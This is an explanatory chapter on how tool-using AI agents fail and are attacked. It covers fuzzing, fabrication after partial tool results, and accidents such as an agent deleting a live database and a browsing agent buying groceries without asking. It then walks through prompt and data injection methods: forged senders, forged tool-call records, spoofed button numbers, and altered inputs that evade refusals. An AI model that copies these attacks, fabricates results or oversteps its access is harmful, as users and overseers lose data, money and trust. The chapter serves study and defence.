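Fuzzing is a standard way to test software by generating large numbers of inputs and watching for failures. *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) tests agents with realistic requests, because random characters don't resemble anything a user would ask and are of little use. It looks for requests that crash a tool or lead to a wrong answer. In one example, a map tool found nothing for a "grocery store near San Jose" but returned ten results for a "supermarket near San Jose, USA". The tool's description didn't indicate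 to the model that the wording mattered.

They tested 32 public tools and 35 they had written themselves. When they looked for wrong answers, ToolFuzz found 622 real failures and raised 534 false alarms, while two simpler methods that just asked a language model for test requests found 11 and 15 real failures. For crashes, ToolFuzz found 41 distinct errors, about as many as the simpler methods (38 and 42), but needed far fewer requests. Revising the tools' descriptions with the help of the failures it found raised an agent's success rate on file-management tasks from about 22% to between 30% and 33%, depending on the tools.

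*ToFu* (2026) fuzzed single tools for security flaws and found 253 verified bugs in 118 open-source Model Context Protocol servers. Neither method covers failures that occur only when several tools are used together, which Milev and colleagues leave to future work.

Wu and colleagues built ChainFuzzer for this purpose. It starts from dangerous operations in the tools' code, such as running a command, and works backwards to the tools that could supply their input, so it doesn't have to test billions of possible chains. This left 2,388 candidate chains across the 20 applications. ChainFuzzer confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the applications, and 302 of them needed more than one tool. When the researchers switched off the search for chains, it found only 63 vulnerabilities.

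In 225 of the 365 cases the harmful input came from the user, and in 140 it came from outside content such as a web page. ChainFuzzer also altered its test inputs to get past the model's refusals. On a sample of confirmed vulnerabilities, 89% of trials had a harmful effect with the alterations and 18% without them. The study therefore shows that the weaknesses exist, but not how often ordinary use would expose them. It covers only five types of code-level flaw, so it would not count a private email forwarded to the wrong person.

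Fuzzing for wrong answers is difficult because many different answers can be right. Property-based testing avoids this by checking a rule that every run must obey, whatever path it takes. For the office assistant, a rule could be that it never writes to anyone outside the thread or the address book. A related method, metamorphic testing, compares runs, for example by checking that a reworded request leads to the same guest list. Huo and colleagues see both as promising foundations for testing agents, but such tests only catch violations of rules that somebody thought to write down. They can also miss rare violations. If an agent breaks a rule in 1% of runs, a tester still has about a 5% chance of seeing no violation in 300 runs.

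Developers can also replay logged runs. They give a new version of the agent the tool results from a real run and see whether an old failure returns. This works until the agent makes a call that isn't in the log, because there is no result to return. Huo and colleagues add that current testing frameworks offer little support for replay.

The remaining option is to leave the model fewer choices by moving steps into fixed code. Mandl and colleagues review one approach, called compiled AI, in which a model helps write a program that, once validated, runs without the model. They also report an experiment by Dhage on regulated tasks, in which forcing the choice of tool, restricting the agent to set states and validating its output had mixed effects on reproducibility. Most configurations became fully reproducible only when a program also checked the format of the agent's plan before any tool call.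 A reproducible agent can still be wrong every time, and fixed code can't handle a request that its programmer didn't anticipate. Some security designs also fix the plan in advance to keep untrusted text from changing it.

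## How do malformed inputs and tool faults lead to unsafe actions without an attacker?

An agent chooses each tool call based on the text in its context, so a defect in that text can lead to a harmful call even when everyone involved means well. Malformed input is text or data that breaks the expected format, omits something the task needs or is cut short. A tool fault is a call that fails or returns something wrong or incomplete. The office assistant regularly encounters both, such as when Dana forgets to give an hour, the mail server is slow, or a search returns only the first ten messages.

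Ordinary programs encounter the same defects, but they usually stop with an error when a required value is missing. A language model can nearly always produce a plausible substitute, so the agent continues.

### Missing and misread arguments

`create_event` needs a start time. If none of Dana's messages gives one, the assistant should ask, but it can instead make up a time, such as ten o'clock, and the runtime will accept the call because the format is valid. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) lists wrong argument values among the most common errors in agents' tool calls.

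In *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied where such errors come from. They read traces from a tool-using model and found five kinds of argument error. The agent may leave out an argument, add one the user never asked for, invent an argument name the tool doesn't have, give a value that doesn't match the task, or give a value of the wrong type or format. They then took 600 traces for each of four models and altered the input in 15 ways, producing 9,000 altered runs per model.

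The most damaging change was removing one detail from the user's request, after which the models filled in values that didn't match the task in 42% to 59% of runs. The missing detail doesn't explain all of these errors. When only the naming style of fields in a tool's result was changed, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini still had off-task values in about 20% of runs, perhaps because their runs vary anyway. Subtracting each model's rate under that harmless change leaves an increase of roughly 30 to 55 percentage points. In some runs the agent looked up the missing detail with another tool, as the office assistant should do with Dana's address.

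All four models are now old, so the comparison between causes is more useful than the rates. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites the same behaviour from another benchmark, Noisy-ToolBench, where agents tended to make up missing arguments instead of asking for them.

Sometimes the input contains the right value but the model misreads it. Dana's "3/4" can mean 3 April or 4 March, "at nine" may refer to her time zone, and a calendar tool may take minutes where the model gives hours. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, the user asked about Australia and the agent set the region to "US". The call is valid, so the tool returns no error message.

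Tool descriptions can also cause errors. When the researchers declared the wrong data types in them, 20% to 24% of runs contained values of the wrong type or format, compared with less than 8% for every other alteration. Renaming the fields in a tool's results made little difference, which fits Princeton's finding that agents mostly cope with changed interfaces.

In *CONTRA* (2026), a study that deliberately looked for harmful behaviour in personal agents, unclear instructions led an agent to message the wrong person. Some agents also deleted large numbers of files or messages without an explicit request. A second model can check a tool call's arguments before the call runs, but *Judges Follow the Reference* found that such checkers accept correct values much less often when the input doesn't show them directly.

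### Results that look complete

Suppose the assistant looks up Dana's team and the tool returns only the first five of nine names. The assistant sends five invitations, and nothing in the trace indicates a problem. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested how four agents handle results like this. They gave the agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and set up one of nine faults in each of 2,100 runs. They graded a final answer as a fabrication if it stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that it couldn't get the data or gave no result.

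| Fault | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one example, a tool returns only half of the rows, and the agent adds them up and reports total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The true fabrication rate for partial results is probably above 38.3%, because the fault left the data unchanged in 84 of those runs.

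To test whether the content of the result mattered, the researchers kept the point of failure fixed and varied only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result and in 16.0% after a plain refusal. For the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was only four percentage points. More capable models didn't always fabricate less. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 63% of answers right and DeepSeek-V4 got 68%, but Haiku fabricated more than three times as often.

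Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, similarly found that agents notice explicit errors more often than plausible wrong values. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks in 1,920 trials, most of them with a single fault. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing. Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked normally, so some of the 58.8% are probably false alarms that happened to coincide with a real fault.

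Models can also notice a tool's error and still pass it on. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) gave 14 models corrupted results from web searches, code execution and a second model acting as an assistant. On average, the models adopted the corrupted content in more than a third of cases for every tool, and in 68.0% for web search. In their written reasoning, they sometimes questioned the result or even gave the correct answer, but they still passed on the wrong one and rarely warned the user.

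It's unclear whether more reasoning helps. When Kaynar and colleagues removed the agents' step-by-step reasoning, fabrications rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs. But when Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, the reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often, changed their next action more often, and recovered about equally well. The two studies made different comparisons, so both results can be right.

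The evidence on simple instructions is mixed as well. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, prompts to verify results reduced the adoption of corrupted content. In Kraishan's study, telling the agent to check each result had no effect, though he tried it on only one pair of models. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to fabricate, which lowered the overall rate to 13.7% but did nothing for partial results, where an agent can't report a gap it hasn't noticed.

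When a result is cut short, the runtime is often the cause. Long outputs such as logs may not fit into the context, so the runtime either truncates them to a fixed length or saves them to a file the model can search. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) compared these options with a chemistry simulator whose reports run to hundreds of thousands of characters. Agents that read the saved report through an outline computed the correct value about as often as the others, but gave it as their answer less often. Keeping the full text therefore doesn't ensure the agent uses the right part of it.

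### A message sent twice

A tool can also do its job and appear to have failed. The assistant's confirmation to Dana could go wrong like this:

1. The model requests `send_mail` with Dana's address and a text confirming Tuesday at ten.
2. The runtime passes the message to the mail server and waits up to 30 seconds for a reply.
3. The server sends the message, but its reply gets lost on the way back.
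4. The runtime stops waiting and adds a timeout error to the context.
5. The context now contains an error and no sign of success, so the model requests `send_mail` again.
6. The server sends the second message and replies normally, and the assistant tells the user that it has confirmed the meeting.

Dana gets two messages, and the user may never find out. A duplicate confirmation is a nuisance, but the same sequence with a payment tool would charge the user twice.

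*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) represents a tool call as (a, r, S, S′), where a is the action, r is the response, and S and S′ are the states of the world before and after the call. A tool is atomic if r always correctly describes the change from S to S′. In the example, r reports a failure although S′ contains a sent message.

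One experiment used 300 simulated runs with a small Gemini model. In one task, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. An agent that retried straight away caused duplicates in 20%, 44% and 72% of runs at low, medium and high fault rates. When the program around the model first checked whether the action had already taken effect, the figures fell to 0%, 16% and 20%. This check can fail if, for example, a sent message is slow to appear in the mailbox.

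The experiment shows the effects of blind retries, but not how often agents make them, because the first agent was instructed to retry without checking. Each percentage also rests on only 25 runs. Kraishan's data better show what agents do by default. After a timeout, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 21.4% of trials, but made at least three identical calls in a row in only 1.1%. A repeated call with different arguments can still do harm, for example by sending a second email with a new opening line.

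Kraishan's results partly support Princeton's finding that most agents cope well with tool faults. With a timeout, 59.6% of trials ended in the same state as a fault-free run, close to the 63.3% agreement between two fault-free runs. The share fell to 39.9% when a tool disappeared. His simulated timeouts did not test the case in which an email had already been sent when the timeout occurred.

### Errors answered with more powerful tools

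If `read_mail` denies access to an archived folder, a cautious assistant tells the user. An assistant that also has a command line might look for another way into the folder, even if the restriction was deliberate.

*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) defines an accidental meltdown as unsafe behaviour in response to an ordinary error. The researchers gave agents everyday tasks, such as summarising a file or retrieving a web page, and simulated errors such as a missing file, a denied permission or a page that no longer exists. No input was hostile. In 64.9% of 2,000 runs with errors, the agent did something the researchers rated as medium or high risk, such as searching through unrelated private files, contacting third parties or getting round access controls. In half of these cases it didn't tell the user. Setting the model to think longer did not reduce the problem.

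The 64.9% figure does not apply to ordinary use, because every run contained an error and several of the tasks had no legitimate solution. A language model did much of the labelling, and some of the labels are debatable. In two of the seven scenarios, for example, the agent encountered a protected file on a computer where it could use administrator rights, and some owners would consider it permitted to use those rights.

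*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) found that coding agents that met a lasting obstacle made unsafe requests, such as trying to read protected credentials, in only 3.89% of runs. When the agents could hand the task to a person, the share fell to 0.68%. In every case, the agent had already gathered enough evidence that it was blocked. The two studies used different tasks and counted different behaviours, so the gap between 64.9% and 3.89% mainly shows how much such rates depend on the test.

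The pattern also occurs outside experiments. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that responded to each failed step by trying one with higher privileges. It appeared to ask for permission but went ahead without waiting for an answer. One explanation is that the agent treated limits on its authority as technical problems to solve. Another is poor engineering, since the agent had broad access, conflicting instructions and only a vague order to stand down. The paper accepts that the second explanation is partly correct.

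Agents that start work on their own may be more prone to unsafe actions. In *CONTRA*, harmful actions were more likely when a periodic signal started the run than when a user did, because the agents tended not to contact the user for confirmation.

### Faults in the program around the model

The same model can behave very differently in different agent programs. Jha and colleagues ran GPT-5 in four such programs and denied it permission to read a file. They recorded attempts to gain higher privileges in 14 of 18 runs with Magentic-One, six with OpenAI's Codex, and one each with Claw Code and HAL.

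A runtime can also have its own faults. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, audited the source code of OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers and that can use their files, browser and stored passwords. They started from 602 security advisories (public notices of flaws) published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, and could recover the flawed code for 446 of them. Reviewers had rated 146 of the flaws as high or critical in severity.

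The flaws fall into five areas: how the runtime builds prompts and stores memories, how it runs tools and skills, how it confines them, how it uses the network, and how it checks who is allowed to do what. The most common type, with 77 cases, was an authorisation check that could be bypassed. In 31 cases, a file path could lead outside the permitted folder.

Such faults can undo correct behaviour by the model. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a dangerous request, but the code that reads its output drops the refusal. A permission check may also run only after the tool call has taken effect, and a better model wouldn't prevent either failure.

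Standard code scanners miss most of these flaws. Two scanners detected 22% and 14% of the flaws in 217 advisories set aside for testing. Rules written for agents raised these rates to 67% and 75%, although flagging anything in a file that the repair had changed counted as a detection. On OpenClaw's current code, only 6 of 50 sampled alarms pointed to real flaws.

Many of the flaws do harm only if somebody exploits them, and the audit doesn't cover timeouts or retries. It shows that the runtime can be at fault, but it can't show how often runtime faults cause accidents.

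### Accidents in use

Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists deleted production databases and unauthorised purchases, both of which have happened, as examples of the harm that agents can do without being compromised.

In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, asked OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought a dozen for about $31, including fees, without asking him first. It could pay because he had logged it in to a grocery-delivery account with a stored payment card. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before a purchase and acknowledged that this safeguard had failed. The reason it failed is less clear, since Fowler had only asked Operator to find eggs.

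In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He wrote on social media that he had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, and that it then deleted the app's live database. The agent had write access to the live data, and Replit did not yet keep a separate development database by default. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and announced that the company would separate the two by default. The agent said the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it. The cause remains uncertain. The agent said it had seen empty query results and panicked, which would mean it misread a result, but a model's account of its earlier behaviour is not reliable evidence.

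Accidents can also start in tests. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured tests. Jha and colleagues describe a smaller case from their own test preparations at Cornell University. They asked an agent running GPT-5.2 to open a text file on a researcher's website, then simulated a page-not-found error. The agent had access to the open web and could write and run scripts, so it searched elsewhere and read every text file in the researcher's public code repositories. One file contained a well-known set of AI safety test questions, including requests for help with a biological weapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached the university administration and campus security. It's debatable how far the agent overstepped, because the files were public and looking elsewhere for a missing file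 is reasonable. But the user had asked for only one file, and a person would probably have reported the broken link.

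## Why does a model obey or believe text it was only meant to read?

When the office assistant opens a stranger's email, the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email as one sequence of tokens. No program decides which tokens may direct the agent and which are only information. The model has learned to treat them differently, but it sometimes mistakes a sentence planted in the email for an instruction, or for a fact that the mail program supplied.

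### One sequence of tokens

The model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The word "cancel" has the same embedding in the user's request as in a stranger's email. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) points out that a conventional model has to infer from context whether a word belongs to an instruction or to data.

The model's later layers combine these numbers through a mechanism called attention, which lets each token take in information from the tokens before it. So when the model fills in a recipient for `send_mail`, both the user's request and the stranger's mail can affect which recipient it chooses.

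### What role markers do

People who used early language models often typed "User:" and "Assistant:" into the text so that the model would answer a question instead of just continuing it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how developers later replaced these labels with special markers that only the provider's software inserts. The markers indicate who is speaking and how much authority the text has. In training, models learn to follow text under the user marker and to treat text under the tool marker as information. But a marker influences the model's output in the same way as every other token in the input, and nothing forces the model to respect it.

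To measure that influence, Ye and colleagues built a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside a model. They wrapped the same passages of neutral web text in each of five markers and trained the probe to tell which marker surrounded a passage. Since the words were the same, the probe could only learn the effect of the marker. They then put users' messages from 200 real conversations under the tool marker. In all four models they tested, text that sounded like a user was still represented internally as user text. The probe classed it as the user's with an average probability of 76% to 88%, and the probability for tool output never exceeded 20%.

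This confusion also predicted whether attacks would work. In 1,000 trials, an agent summarised a web page containing a planted command to upload a secret file. The command stayed the same while the text around it varied. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the probe rated the command least like user text, and 70% of the time when it rated the command most like user text. The surrounding text may have made the command more persuasive in other ways, so this doesn't prove that role confusion caused every success. The four models in the probe study have 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may distinguish the roles better.

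### The comparison with SQL injection

Databases once had a similar problem. Suppose a program looks up a contact by pasting the name between single quotation marks in a command written in SQL, a database language. If the name is O'Brien, the apostrophe ends the name early, and the database treats the remaining letters as part of the command. Usually this just causes an error, but an attacker who chooses the characters carefully can add their own command.

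Parameterised queries solve this. The program sends the command with an empty slot for the name, and the database works out the command's structure without using what goes into the slot. The database only compares the name with the names it has stored, whatever characters the name contains.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against relying on Willison's comparison of prompt injection with SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the centre, argues that a database handles instructions and data differently, so developers can enforce the separation, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. He therefore thinks developers may never be able to fully prevent prompt injection the way they can SQL injection.

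He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. If the confusion is inherent, developers should concentrate on making it rarer and limiting the damage. He also fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when many websites had come to depend on databases and few had protected them.

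A database can also ignore what a stored value means, but the assistant has to understand Dana's mail. If she writes "please invite Priya too", that is an instruction, and the assistant should probably act on it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) similarly argues that a more precise policy than the common rule that a model should follow no instructions in data would require identifying those instructions and deciding which to follow. The paper lists a formal definition of the separation between instructions and data as an open research question.

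Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, go further and argue that perfect prevention inside such a model is impossible. Part of their argument concerns how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking at the numbers inside the model. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

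½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two kinds look. It is 0 if they look the same and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even the best method would mislabel 5% of cases.

For plain embeddings, the overlap is certain, because words like "the" and "should" occur in both kinds of text. For the later layers, which take context into account, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap without proving it, so their preprint doesn't rule out that a trained model could learn to tell the sources apart. They also argue that a finite amount of training can't guarantee the same behaviour for every way of writing the same content. This argument is more convincing, but it is little help in estimating how often a model will fail. The result doesn't apply to designs that process the two kinds of text separately, or that let an outside program decide which tool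 calls to allow.

### Building the boundary into the model

Researchers have also tried to give the model a clearer signal of where each token comes from. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) reported early measurements suggesting that larger models would not solve the problem by themselves. For example, GPT-3.5 separated instructions from data better than GPT-4 did. Those models are now old, and the test used the system prompt to represent instructions and the user's message to represent data.

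Zverev and colleagues gave every token two embeddings, one for instructions and one for data. The data embedding is the instruction embedding rotated by 90 degrees. Across six models, the average success rate of planted instructions fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another, without any training on attacks. In the model they examined most closely, a probe could perfectly distinguish instructions from data right after the embedding step, yet some attacks still worked. A model can therefore contain the information that a text is data and still follow an instruction in it.

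Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, suspected that an instruction-hierarchy signal added only at the input loses its effect in later layers, so they added it at every layer. This reduced the success rate of attacks computed from the model's internals by a factor of 1.6 to 9.2 compared with earlier methods.

The best results so far come from Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, who changed the attention mechanism itself. Attention is divided among many units called heads, each of which gives more weight to some tokens than to others. The method gives each head a learned gate between 0 and 1 for each kind of source and multiplies the weights by it:

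new weight = old weight × gate, rescaled so that all weights add up to 1.

Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to the user's request and to a planted instruction. With a gate of 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the request gets 91% of the weight and the planted instruction 9%. Other heads can leave their gates open, so the model can still find the meeting time in Dana's email. The runtime supplies the source labels, so a stranger can't change them by writing something in an email.

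Shilov and colleagues tested this with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker revises the text based on the target's responses. They trained a second model to write planted instructions that would work on a particular target. Against the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the best attacker succeeded in 97% of cases. A defence based on extra training lowered this to 85%, and the gates lowered it to 10%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 99%, 82% and 1%.

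An attacker with full access to the model's weights still reached a 50% success rate against the gates, but needed about three times as much computing power. On one agent benchmark, the gates lowered the share of harmless tasks Llama completed from 33.7% to 18.3%, although it lost little or nothing on the others. In a test with instructions planted in mail, GPT-OSS-20B warned the user about them in 3.1% of cases with the gates and 11.0% without.

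The gates also depend on correct labels. In most of the agent tests, everything a tool returned was labelled "untrusted", so an email's sender address and body got the same label, although the mail service supplies the address and a stranger writes the body.

### Planted instructions and planted facts

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines that difference within a single tool result. It splits an agent's context into instructions, I, and data, D. The tools or the agent program generate the trusted part of the data, D_T, while outsiders can write the untrusted part, D_U. In an email, the sender field belongs to D_T, and the subject line and body belong to D_U. The attacker's text is D_A, and the sign ‖ means that one text contains another.

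In instruction injection, the model acts almost as if the attacker's text were part of the instructions:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U))

In data injection, it acts almost as if the attacker's text were part of the trusted data:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

The left side is the same in both cases because the attacker can only write into the untrusted part. The right side shows what the model mistakes the text for.

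Suppose the assistant searches the mailbox for "Dana" and `read_mail` returns two messages, one from Dana and one from a stranger who mentions her name. In an instruction injection, the stranger's message would contain an order to forward the user's latest messages to an outside address. If the model obeys, the trace contains a `send_mail` call unrelated to the meeting.

In a data injection, the body of the email starts with a few ordinary lines, then imitates the end of one message and the beginning of another, with Dana's address as the sender. The email contains no instructions to the assistant.

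| | What the mail program returned | What the model may see |
|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | From Dana: Tuesday at ten | From Dana: Tuesday at ten |
| Message 2 | From a stranger: one long body | From a stranger: a short note |
| Message 3 | Does not exist | From Dana: moved to Thursday at four, and a new colleague is joining |

The assistant then books Thursday and sends the details to the "new colleague", whose address belongs to the attacker. It is still doing what the user asked, and the trace looks normal, so checking whether each call fits the request would probably reveal nothing wrong. An instruction to trust only mail from Dana wouldn't help either, because the model would trust the forged sender too.

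### Why inexact punctuation works

Tools often return their results in JSON, a text format that puts braces around each item and quotation marks around field names and contents. If the stranger's mail contains a quotation mark, the mail program puts a backslash before it. A strict parser (a program that reads the format by fixed rules) then treats the mark as part of the text, so the body can't end early and no third message can appear.

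A model has no such parser, so it uses patterns to judge where one item ends and the next begins. To the model, a quotation mark with a backslash looks much like one without, and a passage with a sender, a subject and a body in the usual order looks like a message. This tolerance helps when the model has to read a badly formatted table or a date in an unusual style.

Choi and colleagues tested how exact the imitation has to be. With GPT-5.2, forged entries succeeded in 41.8% of cases when the quotation marks had backslashes, 43.3% with curly quotation marks and 38.8% with dollar signs in place of quotation marks. A strict parser would not have accepted any of these as structure. A complete layout mattered more than exact punctuation. Across six models, complete forged entries succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases, while loose fragments succeeded in 11.8% to 20.0%.

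Because so many characters can pass for punctuation, a filter has to remove a wide range of them. Removing them cut the attack's success rate on JSON to 3.0% or less, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 81–85% to 68–72%. The filter also damaged web addresses and file paths that the model needed to read.

### How often data injection works

These figures come from a test of models without an agent program. In its 157 cases, models answer simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment, about calendars, mail, shared files, web pages and similar data. An attack succeeds if the model gives the planted answer. All six models, which date from 2025 and come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were vulnerable. On web-page data, where the forged entries could use the real punctuation, success rates ranged from 33.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini.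 These percentages are rough because there were only 45 web cases.

Choi and colleagues then tested a complete agent with GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with mail, files, chat, banking and travel. They ran 108 data injections and, for comparison, the benchmark's 935 existing instruction injections. The instruction injections succeeded in 0.2% of cases with no added defence and in 0% to 0.7% with the defences. Data injections did far better:

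| Defence | Successful data injections |
|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% |
| Filter that looks for planted instructions in the input | 50.0% |
| Second model that checks whether actions fit the request | 45.4% |
| Plan made before the agent reads outside data | 40.7% |
| Random tags on field names | 28.7% |
| Separate model for untrusted text, which can't call tools | 25.0% |
| The same, with basic tracking of where data came from | 23.1% |
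| Rules on which tool calls are allowed | 22.2% |
| Separate model with strict tracking of where data came from | 0% |

The input filter detected none of the 108 attacks, since they contained none of the phrases it looks for. The model that checked actions flagged 14, but only one for the right reason. Basic tracking did little because a software fault lost the labels when the separate model extracted a value. Strict tracking stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of harmless tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defence. It completed 83.3% with random tags and 81.4% with rules on tool calls.

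The comparison makes instruction injection look closer to solved than it is. The 935 instruction injections were static, meaning their text was fixed in advance, and developers have had time to prepare for such attacks. In tests by Shilov and colleagues, static instruction injections never succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B or the newer GPT-5.6 Luna, but adaptive ones reached success rates of 97% and 36%, respectively. Choi and colleagues still show that a defence against planted instructions can leave an agent open to planted facts.

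### Tests on shipping agents

Choi and colleagues also demonstrated data injection on products in use, but gave no success rates. Three web agents, Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser, identify the buttons on a page by numbers or positions that an attacker can predict. The researchers planted a product review that imitated a "Read More" button but used the number of the real "Buy Now" button. When a user asked for a summary of the reviews, the agent tried to read more and clicked "Buy Now" instead.

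The attack failed against OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, which gives each button a random identifier. In the tests on models alone, random identifiers cut the attack's success rate on web pages to 0%, but the rate rose to between 60% and 100% when the attacker guessed the identifier correctly.

Two other attacks worked on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one, a stranger's comment on a GitHub project appeared to come from one of its maintainers. When the user told the agent to apply the maintainer's fix, it ran the stranger's command. In the other, the description of a proposed code change contained a forged record of a tool call, which made it look as if the agent had already inspected the code and found it harmless. The agent then accepted malicious code it had never read. The researchers also got ChatGPT and Claude to misidentify the sender of an email.

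Most of these agents ask for the user's approval before acting, but the requests gave users little help. Claude in Chrome didn't show which button it was about to click. Claude Code described the stranger's command as the maintainer's suggestion, because the model had already accepted the forged comment as real.

The researchers informed all four companies before submitting the paper. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied. Woohyuk Choi told The Hacker News, a security news site, that the three larger companies had confirmed the attack was valid, but that his team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned." The site knew of no public reports of data injection outside research.

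All of these attacks assume the attacker knows how the agent formats its data. If the program runs on the user's computer, an attacker can install a copy and look. Cloud services do some of the formatting on their own servers, where outsiders can't see it. The researchers recovered those formats by jailbreaking the models into revealing them, which took varying amounts of effort with GPT, Claude and Gemini. A company's small and large models often share a format, so an attacker can start with the small one, which is usually easier to jailbreak. Choi expects attackers to remain able to extract the formats as models improve, because models can't be reliably prevented from revealing them.

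## How does one planted text lead to a harmful action?

A planted text can only do harm through the agent that reads it, because the agent has access to the user's mailbox or calendar and the attacker does not. Several steps must all succeed before the text causes damage.

### From a stranger's email to a leak

Suppose a stranger wants to read the user's recent mail and knows from a company website that the user works with Dana. An attack on the office assistant could go like this:

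1. The stranger sends the user a message that mentions Dana.
2. The user asks the assistant to sort out the meeting. `read_mail` searches for "Dana" and returns the stranger's message along with hers.
3. The model takes a sentence in the stranger's message for an instruction to forward the latest mail to an outside address.
4. The assistant calls `read_mail` again, this time for all recent messages. The mail server returns them because the request comes from the user's own account.
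5. The assistant calls `send_mail`, and the messages go to the stranger.
6. The assistant arranges the meeting and tells the user that it is done.

The run has fewer steps if the model instead accepts a false fact, such as a new address for Dana, and the assistant sends the meeting details there. The harmful action can also be a change rather than a leak, such as moving a meeting to the wrong day.

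The chance that one message does harm is a product of three probabilities:

P(harm) = P(agent reads the text) × P(model adopts it, if read) × P(harmful call goes through, if adopted)

Invented values of 10%, 5% and 50% multiply to 0.25%, or one success per 400 messages. But an attacker can send 10,000 messages at almost no cost and expect 25 of them to work. Because so few messages work, finding a planted text is weak evidence that it harmed anyone.

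### The confused deputy

Every permission check in this example gives the correct result, since the user's account is allowed to read the user's mail. The attack works because the assistant is a confused deputy, a term David C applied to language models. The term comes from a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy about a compiler, a program that translates source code. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file for its debugging output, and when one user named the billing file in that directory, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

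One remedy is for the user to pass a permission along with the file name, so that the compiler uses the user's permission instead of its own. If the assistant worked this way, a call it made for a stranger would fail, because the stranger has no permission to read the mailbox. But it is hard to tell whom the assistant is making a call for. The compiler received the file name in a field that only the user filled in, whereas the assistant's model generates calls from a context that mixes the user's request with the stranger's message, and nothing in a call shows which of them led to it.

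### The lethal trifecta

To steal data through planted text, an attacker needs an agent that has three abilities at once. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists them as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward. The office assistant has all three with just two tools, because `read_mail` provides both the private data and the untrusted content, and `send_mail` can send the data out.

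Removing any one of the three stops the theft, but other harm may still be possible:

| Removed | In the example | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The assistant works from a public booking inbox with nothing secret in it | Make the assistant send spam or false information in the user's name |
| Untrusted content | It reads only notes that the user wrote | Nothing, unless outsiders can reach the context another way |
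| Outward communication | It can't send mail or invite guests | Put false entries in the calendar, or make the assistant give the user a false answer |

The middle row gives the most protection, but an assistant that can't read Dana's mail can't arrange a meeting with her. Outward communication is easy to overlook. Even without `send_mail`, the assistant can send text from the mailbox to an outside guest if `create_event` sends invitations. For Willison, outward communication also includes any tool that can request a web address or load an image, and even a link that the user might click.

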